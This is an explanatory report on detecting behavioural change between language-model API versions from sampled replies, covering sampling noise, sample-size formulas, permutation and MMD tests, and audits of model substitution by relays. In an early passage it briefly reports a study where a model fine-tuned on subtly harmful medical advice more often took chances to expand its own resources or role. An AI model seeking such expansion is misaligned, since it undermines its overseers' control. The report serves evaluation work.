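# Detecting behavioural change between language model versions from sampled outputs

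## What counts as a change in behaviour, and what can an outside auditor see?

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and writes a text in reply. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive replies. They regularly replace the models behind the API, and a replacement can change how often the model refuses a request, how long its answers are, or whether it follows an instruction about format. An outside auditor has only API access and wants to know what changed between an older and a newer model, which together form a version pair.

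### A model as a distribution over replies

A language model usually gives different replies when sent the same prompt twice. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. This process defines a conditional distribution P(y | x), the probability of each possible reply y to a prompt x. If P is the older version's distribution and Q is the newer version's, then behaviour has changed, in the widest sense, if P and Q differ on any prompt.

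A setting called temperature controls how much the replies vary. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a model gives "Yes" 60% and "No" 40% at a temperature of 1, the figures become 69% and 31% at 0.5, and 98% and 2% at 0.1. Low temperatures make replies steadier, but they also hide differences between versions. A version that gives "Yes" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would look almost identical at 0.1 to one that gives it 90% of the time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, raise this objection to audits that always take the most probable token, because such audits compare the models' top choices, while users mostly receive random draws.

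In any case, auditors often can no longer choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page records that the company removed the temperature setting from its API in October 2026, and that its newer models already rejected any value but the default. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an error message showing that one GPT-5 model also rejected other values. So auditors have to accept sampling noise, meaning differences between two sets of outputs that arise only because a model answers the same prompt differently each time.

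An auditor also can't send every prompt, so they choose a set of prompts, give each a weight, and compare the versions on this prompt distribution. Gao and colleagues call it π and compare π(x)P(y | x) with π(x)Q(y | x). The results hold for π and may not hold for other prompt distributions. Even for a single prompt, the number of possible replies is enormous. Llama 3, one of the models Gao and colleagues studied, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows 128,256²⁵⁰ conceivable 250-token replies.

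### What comes back through the API, and what does not

Some services return the probabilities of the tokens in a reply, usually as logarithms, which would make an auditor's work much cheaper. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), only a fraction of public endpoints (each being one model served by one provider) offer them. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user posted an error message stating that OpenAI's API does not support them with reasoning models, although the thread also shows GPT-5.1 returning some.

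The auditor does not get the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine the distribution), the training data or, in most consumer products, the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the provider places before the user's text. Reasoning models also write out working before they answer, and providers withhold that text. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, customers get a count of the hidden tokens and an optional summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* page describes a similar arrangement, in which a different model writes the summary and newer models return one only if the customer asks. If the summaries read differently after an update, the cause may be a change in the model that writes them.

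Default settings can also spoil a comparison. A request with no thinking parameter runs without reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 but with reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5, where customers cannot turn it off. An auditor who changes only the model name therefore changes both the model and whether it reasons. Turning reasoning on or off can have a very large effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, this model passed up chances to expand its own resources or role 30 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the gap was about one point, which is within the noise.

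Outside auditors can sample a model only until its provider retires it. Requests to retired Claude models fail, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retirement. It gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on November 23, 2026, that the model would retire on January 22, 2027. OpenAI gives six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for preview models. Its GPT-5 and o3 shut down on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 follow on January 14, 2027. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It keeps the weights but does not currently offer them to the public.

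Once the older version is no longer available, the auditor has only its saved replies, and cannot send it new prompts or check whether an odd reply was a fluke. Before then, it helps to save several replies per prompt, along with the exact settings, and to include prompts on subjects that nobody is worried about yet. Collecting the replies in two separate batches lets the auditor compare the older version with itself, which is the most direct way to see how much noise to expect.

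### A small example and its vocabulary

Suppose an auditor asks each version the same question about the safe dose of a common medicine 20 times. The older version refuses 4 times and the newer one refuses 12 times. The difference could be due to an increase in the underlying refusal rate or to chance.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption it tries to refute. Here that is the assumption that both versions refuse this prompt at the same underlying rate. If so, the labels "older" and "newer" on the forty replies carry no information, and the auditor can shuffle them freely. Of all the ways to deal forty replies, 16 of them refusals, into two piles of twenty, about 2.2% give a gap of eight or more in either direction. That 2.2% is the p-value: the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Getting it by shuffling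 labels is called a permutation test. (It is not the probability that the versions are the same, which is how people often read it.)

An auditor who reports a change whenever the p-value falls below 5% will raise a false alarm in up to about 5% of tests on unchanged models. This rate can be checked directly with a same-model comparison. Kaplan put every question twice to each of 40 model configurations and compared the two batches of answers, which differ only by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases on one set of questions and in 1 on another, roughly what chance should produce.

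The opposite error is to miss a real change. A test's power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size when one exists. If the true refusal rates had been 20% and 30%, twenty replies from each version would usually have been too few to detect the difference. "No significant difference" is therefore nearly worthless unless the auditor also reports how large a change the test could have detected, which depends mostly on the number of prompts and replies.

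Someone also has to decide which replies count as refusals. A person can read forty replies, but for forty thousand, auditors use an LLM judge, a language model that receives a reply and a criterion and returns a verdict. A behaviour score is the number that a judge or a program assigns to a reply for one property. Judges make mistakes, so part of any measured change may come from them. In Kaplan's study that part was small. The judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time on a second pass over 600 replies, and it accounted for between 2% and 16% of the variability in comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. The study tested only one judge on fairly clear-cut questions, and judges could easily do worse on subtler properties.

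### Has anything changed, has this changed, and what changed?

The refusal example tests one named behaviour. An auditor with a list of such behaviours picks a score for each, decides how much change to tolerate, and measures it. But a list covers only what its compilers thought of. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on real users' prompts and found undocumented differences in format and tone. A safety checklist would probably not cover the use of tables, but the newer version put Markdown tables in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%. It also used mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%.

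To find such changes, an auditor has to look for differences between the versions without a specific candidate in mind, a task known as model diffing. It usually produces a set of statements of the form "the newer version does this more than the older one". Each statement is a hypothesis until someone tests it on prompts that weren't used to generate it.

An auditor can also test only *whether anything changed*. The null hypothesis is then that P and Q are equal across the whole prompt distribution, and the auditor uses a two-sample test to check whether one distribution could have produced both sets of samples. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, the auditor learns that the replies differ, and perhaps by how much on some scale, but not how, for example whether the newer version is ruder or just uses more commas.

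Knowing only that something has changed is very useful when the provider has announced nothing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. Nobody outside the companies can confirm the changes. Two providers, when asked about theirs, said they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. A customer in that position wants an alert first and can then investigate the cause, which might be new weights or a fault in the serving software.

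An auditor learns almost nothing from running the same test on two announced releases, because everyone already knows they differ. Gao and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a very light round of further training, 42 small updates, and their test detected the difference more than half the time from 250 replies per model, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were snippets of Wikipedia. When they substituted a different model, the test detected it every time, except between close relatives in the Llama family, where it succeeded about three times in four. Two releases that a company trained separately and sells under different names will differ on almost any prompt distribution. If the test fails to reject, the auditor probably collected too few replies, and if it rejects with a very small p-value, the auditor has mainly learned that the sample was large. For an announced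 pair, the auditor's task is to measure named behaviours and find others that nobody has named yet.

### The argument over GPT-4 in 2023

An early and much-discussed attempt at this kind of audit shows how easily an accurate measurement can lead to a wrong conclusion. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at a temperature of 0.1, on tasks whose answers are easy to mark.

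In one task in the first version of the study, the models had to reason step by step to decide whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four because it had stopped showing its working and gave only the answer. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, but Zou, a co-author, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say, in general, whether the models were getting better or worse.

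Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test set were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100%. They ran the same models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In their interpretation, none of the models had been testing for primality, and the change was in their default answer.

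The latest version of the study uses 1,000 questions, including both primes and composites. GPT-4's accuracy falls less sharply than in the original version, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rises from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's June score is about what a model would get by always answering "composite" on an evenly split set, which fits the critics' account. Its March score fits less well, because if half the questions are the original primes, 84.0% overall implies that the model also got around 70% of the composites right, and always guessing "prime" would get none of them. Part of the discrepancy may be that Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with small factors, which are easy to spot. Their correction therefore seems right about the size and meaning of the drop, but perhaps too strong in holding that all four models were equally bad.

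The coding result depended on the scoring method rather than the prompts. Chen and colleagues submitted raw replies to 50 easy problems to LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests, and the share it accepted from GPT-4 fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun wrapping its code in formatting marks, which made the raw text invalid as a program. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this scoring penalised the model for trying to be helpful. When Chen and colleagues stripped out everything that was not code, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The same replies therefore give a 42-point fall or an 18-point rise, and both figures are correct. The fall is the relevant figure for a developer whose software feeds replies straight into a Python interpreter, and the rise is the relevant one for someone asking whether GPT-4 had become a worse programmer.

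Two other findings from the later version have held up better than the headline result. On 1,506 opinion-poll questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Running the March snapshot twice gave 2.8% disagreement, and running the June snapshot twice gave 7.0%, so noise explains only a small part of the 27%. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version fixed some old errors and made new ones. Fixes and new errors offset each other in a total score, so the score can stay the same even when many answers change.

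Narayanan and Kapoor based their argument on the difference between capability and behaviour. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt, and behaviour is what it does under the prompts it actually gets. Models acquire capabilities mostly in pre-training, which is long and expensive. Providers often repeat the cheaper fine-tuning stage, which can suppress an ability or bring it out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected behaviour to drift between snapshots while capabilities stayed much the same. This assumes that the snapshots share one pre-trained model, which an auditor comparing two releases today usually cannot confirm.

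A lower score on a fixed set of prompts is evidence that behaviour has changed, but it doesn't establish that the model has lost an ability. To argue that, the auditor would have to try other prompts and settings and fail with those too, and even then somebody might find a wording that works. Behavioural change can still do harm. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a customer whose product has just broken gets little comfort from hearing that the model still has the ability.

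## How many samples separate a real change from sampling noise?

About 20 replies from each version are enough to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 20% to 60%, but detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 from each. An auditor can calculate these numbers before sending any prompts.

### Comparing two rates

Suppose the older version shows some behaviour in a share p₁ of its replies and the newer version in a share p₂. The auditor collects n replies from each, one per prompt. The observed difference between the two shares will miss the true difference by some amount, and the standard error (SE) measures how large that miss typically is:

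SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

If nothing has changed, the observed difference lands more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in only 5% of audits. A test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore reports a change beyond that point. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass the test only half the time, since the observed difference falls short of the true one as often as it exceeds it. For 80% power the true difference has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the truth 20% of the time. That makes 2.8 standard errors in all. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.8 × SE, squaring and solving for n gives

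n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Rate in older version | Rate in newer version | Replies needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 13.9% | about 57 |
| 5.2% | 11.1% | about 330 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The first two rows use the rates that Kempf and colleagues measured for tables and mathematical notation in two versions of Gemini. The third uses made-up rates for a harmful behaviour that doubles in frequency. It needs about 400 times as many replies as the first because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the sample (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018, *Statistical primer*). For a rare behaviour that doubles from a rate p, the formula reduces to roughly 23.5/p, so a doubling from 1 in 10,000 would take 235,000 replies per version.

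The multiplier depends on how much error the auditor accepts. It rises from 7.84 to 10.5 for 90% power, and to 11.7 for 80% power with a 1% false alarm rate. An auditor who tests many behaviours at once needs a lower false alarm rate for each test. Checking the data repeatedly raises the "optional stopping" problem, which *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) mentions.

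The figure of 57 is rough because the normal curve behind the 1.96 is a poor fit for counts of rare events. In 57 replies, the older version would produce 0.4 tables on average, and two times in three it would produce none. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against relying on the normal curve with fewer than a few hundred data points. In its simulations, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a behaviour never appears, the usual interval shrinks to zero width, wrongly implying that the rate is known exactly. For a single rate, the paper recommends the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software, or a simple Bayesian one.

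Fisher's exact test, the label-shuffling calculation from the refusal example, is a safe but conservative way to compare two rates. It keeps the false alarm rate at or below its stated level for any sample size. With this test, 57 replies per version give about 71% power to detect the change in tables, and reaching 80% takes about 65. The difference is small enough that an auditor can cover it by rounding up generously.

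### Behaviour that almost never happens

If a behaviour has a true rate p, the chance that n independent replies contain no instance of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero harmful replies out of 300 is therefore still compatible with a rate of 1%, and a service that sends a million replies a day could be sending about 10,000 harmful ones. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000 at the same 5% level, an auditor would need about 30,000 replies with no harmful ones among them.

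The same arithmetic applies to behaviour that depends on a trigger, such as a particular phrase or topic. If 1 prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, about 30,000 random prompts give a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Sending the same prompts again does not raise that chance, so an auditor who sends 3,000 random prompts ten times each also gets 30,000 replies but has only a 26% chance of including the trigger.

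Even 30,000 prompts can be too few. If the newer version misbehaves only half the time when it meets the trigger, the number of prompts needed doubles. One bad reply is also weak evidence that the rate went up. When the older version shows none and both samples are the same size, the newer version must produce at least six instances for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 5%. For a behaviour that appears on 1 prompt in 10,000, an 80% chance of seeing at least six instances requires about 79,000 prompts per version.

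If the older version is still online, an auditor can follow up a single bad reply with only a few dozen calls. The auditor sends that prompt 20 or 50 times to each version and compares only the new replies. This can establish a change on that prompt, but it doesn't estimate how often users run into the problem. The auditor can also write prompts that seem likely to contain a trigger, but the resulting rate describes only those prompts and could be far above the rate in ordinary use.

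### Why both versions should get the same prompts

If the newer version happens to receive more questions about drugs and weapons, it will refuse more often even if nothing has changed. Random selection evens this out on average, but in any one audit the imbalance adds noise. Sending identical prompts to both versions removes it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance (the squared standard error) of the difference between versions A and B over n prompts as

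[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the prompts that draw a behaviour from one version also tend to draw it from the other. Two versions from one company will usually agree a good deal on that. Miller gives an example with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Pairing then halves the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the number of prompts. (Miller's text puts the saving at a third, but this looks like a slip: 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 is half of 1/6.)

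To get this benefit, the auditor has to subtract the scores prompt by prompt and calculate the standard error from those differences. Combining separate error bars for the two versions ignores the pairing.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how much pairing helps on real tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points to reach a p-value of 5% if the analysis ignores the pairing. With pairing, 8 points are enough, and averaging many answers per problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4. Wang also found that with one answer per question, the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), about half of what the formula for two separate rates assumes. If formatting habits followed the same pattern, the 330 replies needed for mathematical notation would fall to about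 170. But Wang measured only whether answers were correct, so an auditor of other behaviours should still plan for 330 replies, though fewer may be enough.

### More prompts, or more replies per prompt?

A change in behaviour is seldom the same on every prompt. A version that has taken to using tables will put one into a comparison of phones and leave it out of a poem. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true difference from prompt to prompt, and σ² the variance among one version's replies to the same prompt. With m prompts and k replies per prompt from each version, the standard error of the average difference is

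SE = √( τ²/m + 2σ²/(mk) )

The 2 is there because both versions' replies vary. Suppose τ is 0.3 and σ² is 0.2, and the auditor can collect 250 replies from each version.

| Design | Standard error | Smallest change detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 prompts × 10 replies | 0.072 | 20 points |
| 250 prompts × 1 reply | 0.044 | 12 points |

Both designs use the same number of replies. In the first, differences between prompts average out over only 25 of them, so more replies per prompt can't bring the standard error below 0.3/√25, or 0.06.

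So if prompts are free, the best plan is one reply per prompt, perhaps with a second reply to some of them to measure σ². If prompts are expensive, for example because a doctor has to write each one, the best number of replies per prompt is √(c × σ²/τ²), where c is the cost of a prompt divided by the cost of a reply. With the figures above, ten replies per prompt is the right choice only if a prompt costs about 45 times as much as a reply, which is far more than it costs an auditor to draw one from a public collection of real users' prompts.

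Wang's measurements give some support to the opposite policy of repeating prompts. Between models of similar ability, the noise from random answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the question part of the standard error was about a sixth of the answer part. This corresponds to a small τ in the formula, which makes the standard errors of the two designs nearly equal (0.041 and 0.040 when τ is 0.05). Using repeats instead of new prompts therefore raises the standard error only slightly when a change is spread evenly over prompts, but much more when it is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt. An auditor rarely knows in advance which case applies, so more prompts are the safer choice.

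Repeating prompts makes more sense when no new ones are available, as on a fixed benchmark, but even then rewording them may be a better use of the calls. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways to allocate a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Asking each question three times in the same words produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using new questions first and then, once those ran out, new wordings. That experiment estimated one model's score. The extra error from repeating could be smaller when estimating a difference between versions, because part of the variation between questions cancels.

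### These prompts, or prompts like these?

The argument for using more prompts applies only if the auditor wants to know about prompts outside the test. If only the 25 chosen prompts matter, differences between them no longer add error, so the term τ²/m drops out and the standard error for 25 prompts with 10 samples each falls from 0.072 to 0.040. Suppose the newer version refuses 10 percentage points more often in this audit. That difference is 2.5 standard errors, and so significant, if the claim is only about these 25 prompts, but it is 1.4 standard errors, and not significant, if the claim is about prompts like these in general.

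NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes the same two targets, which it calls benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. In its data from 22 models, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

To show that a service has changed at all, an auditor needs only the narrow claim, because a change in the distribution of replies to even one prompt means that something behind the API has changed. Gao and colleagues could therefore reasonably use 25 prompts with ten replies each. They still repeated their power experiments on ten different sets of 25 prompts, since a test that works well on one set might work badly on another. A statement such as "the newer version is more cautious about medicine" needs the wider claim, which requires prompts drawn at random from a larger collection and extends only to that collection. If the auditor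 picks 25 prompts by hand, the formula still produces a standard error, but it doesn't support the wider claim because the prompts are not a random sample.

A common mistake is to analyse the 250 replies per version as if each came from a separate prompt. With the figures above, this gives a standard error of 0.044, but the correct value for new prompts is 0.072. If the versions differ on individual prompts but not on average, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate will then wrongly detect an average change about 23% of the time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability* calls a closely related error the "fixed-effect fallacy", after a known problem in psychology experiments.

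That 2026 paper on creative tasks finds it in studies that treat one reply as representative of everything a model might write for a prompt.

Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text, and 1.9 times on MGSM, which has each maths question in several languages. The remedy is to average the replies within each prompt or group of related prompts, take the difference between versions for each, and compute the standard error from those differences. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that even this standard error is somewhat too small when there are few groups.

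Comparing a model with itself will not reveal the mistake in the pooled error bar. The true difference is zero on every prompt, so τ is zero and the error bar looks correct. It becomes too narrow only when the true difference between two versions varies from prompt to prompt.

Kaplan avoids the problem by writing six paraphrases of each question and using the question, not the paraphrase, as the unit of analysis. With 30 questions on self-interest, the smallest change detectable with 80% power was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time. For models with more varied answers, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a 5-point change would have taken 50 to 140 questions.

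The choice of judge can add error that more prompts do not remove. In Messing's safety and ideology applications, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also accounted for the choice of judge and wording. Comparing versions is easier than scoring one model, because a judge's strictness cancels out of the difference if it is the same for both versions, though a bias against the newer version's style does not cancel.

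### A significant change can be too small to matter

In the refusal example, the p-value was 2.2% and the rise was 40 points, with a rough 95% interval from 12 to 68. If an auditor collected 100,000 replies per version and found that the share opening with a greeting had risen from 50.0% to 50.6%, the p-value would be 0.7%. That is stronger evidence of a change, but the interval would run from 0.2 to 1.0 points, and few people would care about a change that small.

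The auditor therefore has to decide what size of change matters, preferably before seeing the data. Hickey and colleagues point out that in medicine a statistician can't supply this number, because it depends on what helps patients. For language models, it depends on the harm the change could do. A rise of one percentage point in how often a model greets users is trivial, but a rise of 0.1 percentage points in how often it gives dangerous medical advice means 1,000 more dangerous answers in every million.

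*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) argues that once that threshold is set, a confidence interval is more useful than a p-value. If the whole interval lies between zero and the threshold, the change is real but too small to matter. If the interval includes zero and extends past the threshold, the audit used too few samples to distinguish no change from one that matters.

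The same reasoning lets an auditor limit how large an undetected change could be. In Kaplan's comparison of harmful and correct medical training with reasoning on, the 95% interval around the one-point gap ran from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 1.4. That rules out a 5-point shift, but only for those kinds of question in that setting.

Small audits also tend to overestimate the changes they find, because an estimate has to be large to reach significance. In Kaplan's preliminary run, one trait fell by about 18 points, with an interval from roughly 7 to 30. On newly written questions, it fell by 12 points.

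## Can a test tell whether two versions write from the same distribution?

The calculations so far apply to one behaviour that the auditor has named and can score. The auditor can run a two-sample test without naming a behaviour, but needs a way to measure how much two sets of replies differ.

### Counting identical replies

For one-word answers, it is enough to compare how often each version gives each answer. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, and the older version answers "blue" 30 times out of 50 while the newer one does so 12 times out of 50. A chi-squared test, the standard test for tables of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03%.

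Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used this idea to build a low-cost audit of relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models and could secretly substitute a cheaper one. They wrote five prompts that each ask for a choice from a short list, sent each prompt 50 times, and ran a chi-squared test per prompt. They then combined the five p-values with a formula that lets one very small value dominate, since two models may differ on only some of the prompts.

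They tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Even the substitution that was hardest to detect gave an average p-value of about 0.005. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit of 250 requests was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The 5,000 reference replies cost less than a dollar per model, and later audits can reuse them.

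An audit like this shows only that a model picks from lists differently. To learn whether its essays or medical advice have changed, the auditor has to compare long replies, which almost never repeat. If two replies that have matched so far share the next token 80% of the time, they match over 50 tokens with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. An audit with 25 prompts and ten replies per prompt from each version contains 4,750 pairs of replies to the same prompt. About 14 in 15 such audits would contain no identical pair, whether or not the model had changed.

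Gao and colleagues measured how badly this hurts. They compared Llama 3 8B with a copy that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 32. (Providers often store weights less precisely to save memory, which is called quantization.) With ten replies per prompt, the two methods detected the 4-bit copy this often:

| Prompts | Counting identical replies | Comparing replies position by position |
|---|---|---|
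| Wikipedia passages to continue | 5% | 93% |
| Open-ended chat requests | 48% | 100% |
| Code to complete | 77% | 100% |

Counting does best on code, presumably because a model often completes a short function in exactly the same way twice.

### Giving partial credit for similarity

The method in the right-hand column gives two replies partial credit for being alike. It needs a kernel, which is a function k that takes two replies and returns a number for their similarity. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, combines three averages of that number:

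MMD = (average similarity of two older replies) + (average similarity of two newer replies) − 2 × (average similarity of an older and a newer reply)

In symbols, if y and y′ are independent replies from the older version P, and z and z′ from the newer version Q,

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

If the versions share one distribution, the average similarity between replies is the same within the older set, within the newer set and across the two, so the MMD is zero. If the versions differ in a way that the kernel detects, replies are on average less alike across the sets than within them, and the MMD is positive. (Many texts call this quantity the squared MMD.) The auditor compares only replies to the same prompt and averages the result over prompts.

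Suppose each version writes three two-token replies, and the similarity between two replies is the share of positions at which they match. The older version writes ab, ab and ac. The newer one writes db, dc and ac.

- Within the older set, ab and ab score 1, and each of the two pairings of ab with ac scores 0.5. The average is 0.667.
- Within the newer set, db and dc score 0.5, dc and ac score 0.5, and db and ac score 0. The average is 0.333.
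- Across the sets there are nine pairs, and their scores add up to 3.5. The average is 0.389, and twice that is 0.778.

The statistic is therefore 0.667 + 0.333 − 0.778 = 0.222.

To find out whether 0.222 is large, the auditor runs a permutation test, as in the refusal example, and recomputes the statistic for each regrouping of the replies. There are only 20 ways to split six replies into two sets of three, and 10 of them give 0.222 or more, so the p-value is 0.5. If both versions wrote from the same distribution, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time.

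No result from three replies per version could have been significant at the 5% level. The split of the six replies with the highest statistic, 0.778, puts ab, ab and db in one set and ac, ac and dc in the other. Swapping the two sets leaves the statistic unchanged, so at least two of the 20 possible splits share the highest value, and the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 10%. With four replies from each version there are 70 splits, and the minimum drops to 2.9%. With 250 from each there are too many splits to check, so the software tries perhaps 1,000 at random.

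If the auditor has fixed the number of replies per prompt, they should shuffle only within each prompt, because only replies to the same prompt are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) shuffle this way in *AgentProv*.

### Which similarity to use

Exact matching is a kernel that returns 1 for identical replies and 0 for all others. The all-substrings kernel counts every stretch of text that two replies have in common. With either kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so a test with enough replies would detect any difference. The Hamming kernel, used in the toy case, does not guarantee this.

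The Hamming kernel compares how often each token appears at each position, but ignores which tokens appear together. If an older version writes ab half the time and cd half the time, and a newer one writes ad and cb equally often, the two never produce the same reply. But in both versions the first token is equally likely to be a or c, and the second is equally likely to be b or d. The Hamming MMD is therefore exactly zero, and sampling more replies won't reveal the difference.

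Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that the Hamming kernel was the most powerful of the three for nearly every change they tried, and that its power fell the least as replies grew from 1 token to 50. A guarantee that holds with unlimited replies is of little use to a tester who has ten per prompt. The all-substrings kernel was also so slow that they ran only 20 simulations with it instead of 100.

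They also tried a kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one reply into another. It detected the 4-bit Llama 3 8B only 15% of the time. The kernel's value shrinks exponentially with the number of edits, so two replies twenty edits apart score almost zero, and on long text the kernel behaves much like exact matching.

Comparing by position has its own weakness, because one extra character at the start shifts everything after it. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the Hamming test rejected every time on a copy of Mistral 7B hosted by Hugging Face. They traced this to a missing space at the beginning of each reply, and after they restored it the test rejected only 21% of the time. It is therefore worth checking the replies for such differences, and removing the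 ones that don't matter, before running a Hamming test.

An auditor who cares about meaning more than wording can first turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) reports about 83% power on oncology notes with this approach, at a false alarm rate near 6%. It also warns that different texts can end up with the same embedding, in which case the test can miss a change in wording altogether. (A trained classifier, which a later section covers, learns its own measure of difference from the replies.)

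### How sensitive the Hamming test is

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a 100-character excerpt from Wikipedia in one of five languages, and sampled continuations of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They compared five open-weight models with quantized copies and with watermarked copies, which favour certain tokens so that software can later recognise their text. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test's median power was 77.4%. On unchanged models, its false alarm rate was between 4% and 7%, close to the intended 5%.

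Detection rates varied widely around the median. An 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B was detected 79% of the time, but an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. The Hamming test was weakest at detecting half precision, which stores weights in 16 bits instead of 32. Other tests eventually reached full power against half precision as the sample grew, but the Hamming test improved slowly. This could be because half precision mostly changes which tokens occur together, though nobody has shown that it does.

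Detection depended on the prompts as well as the model. When all 25 passages were in English, the test detected the 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B 49% of the time. With French or Spanish passages, it detected it every time. An auditor who had tried only English might have concluded that the change was too small to worry about.

The 77.4% is also somewhat too high for outside auditors, because it comes from comparing tokens. APIs usually return plain text, and two models may divide text into tokens differently, so auditors often have to compare characters instead. Comparing characters lowered the test's power to detect the 4-bit Llama 3 8B from 93% to 38%. Collecting 50 replies per prompt instead of ten raised it to 100%, but made the test five times as expensive.

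The test detected even light fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples of unrelated text. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for everything, so an auditor may detect it without guessing what the training was about. Within the Llama family, the test distinguished Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B 76% of the time. It distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B 75% of the time when the smaller model was the reference, but only 53% when the larger one was. The choice of reference matters because Gao and colleagues mostly computed p-values by drawing thousands of extra replies from that model. A permutation test treats the two sets of replies alike, and it had similar power in a smaller check. It is also more practical for closed models, where every extra reply costs money.

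With the newer version's sample fixed at 250 replies, increasing the older version's sample to as many as 10,000 raised the Hamming test's power only slightly. Greater power is therefore only a minor reason to collect many replies before the older version is retired.

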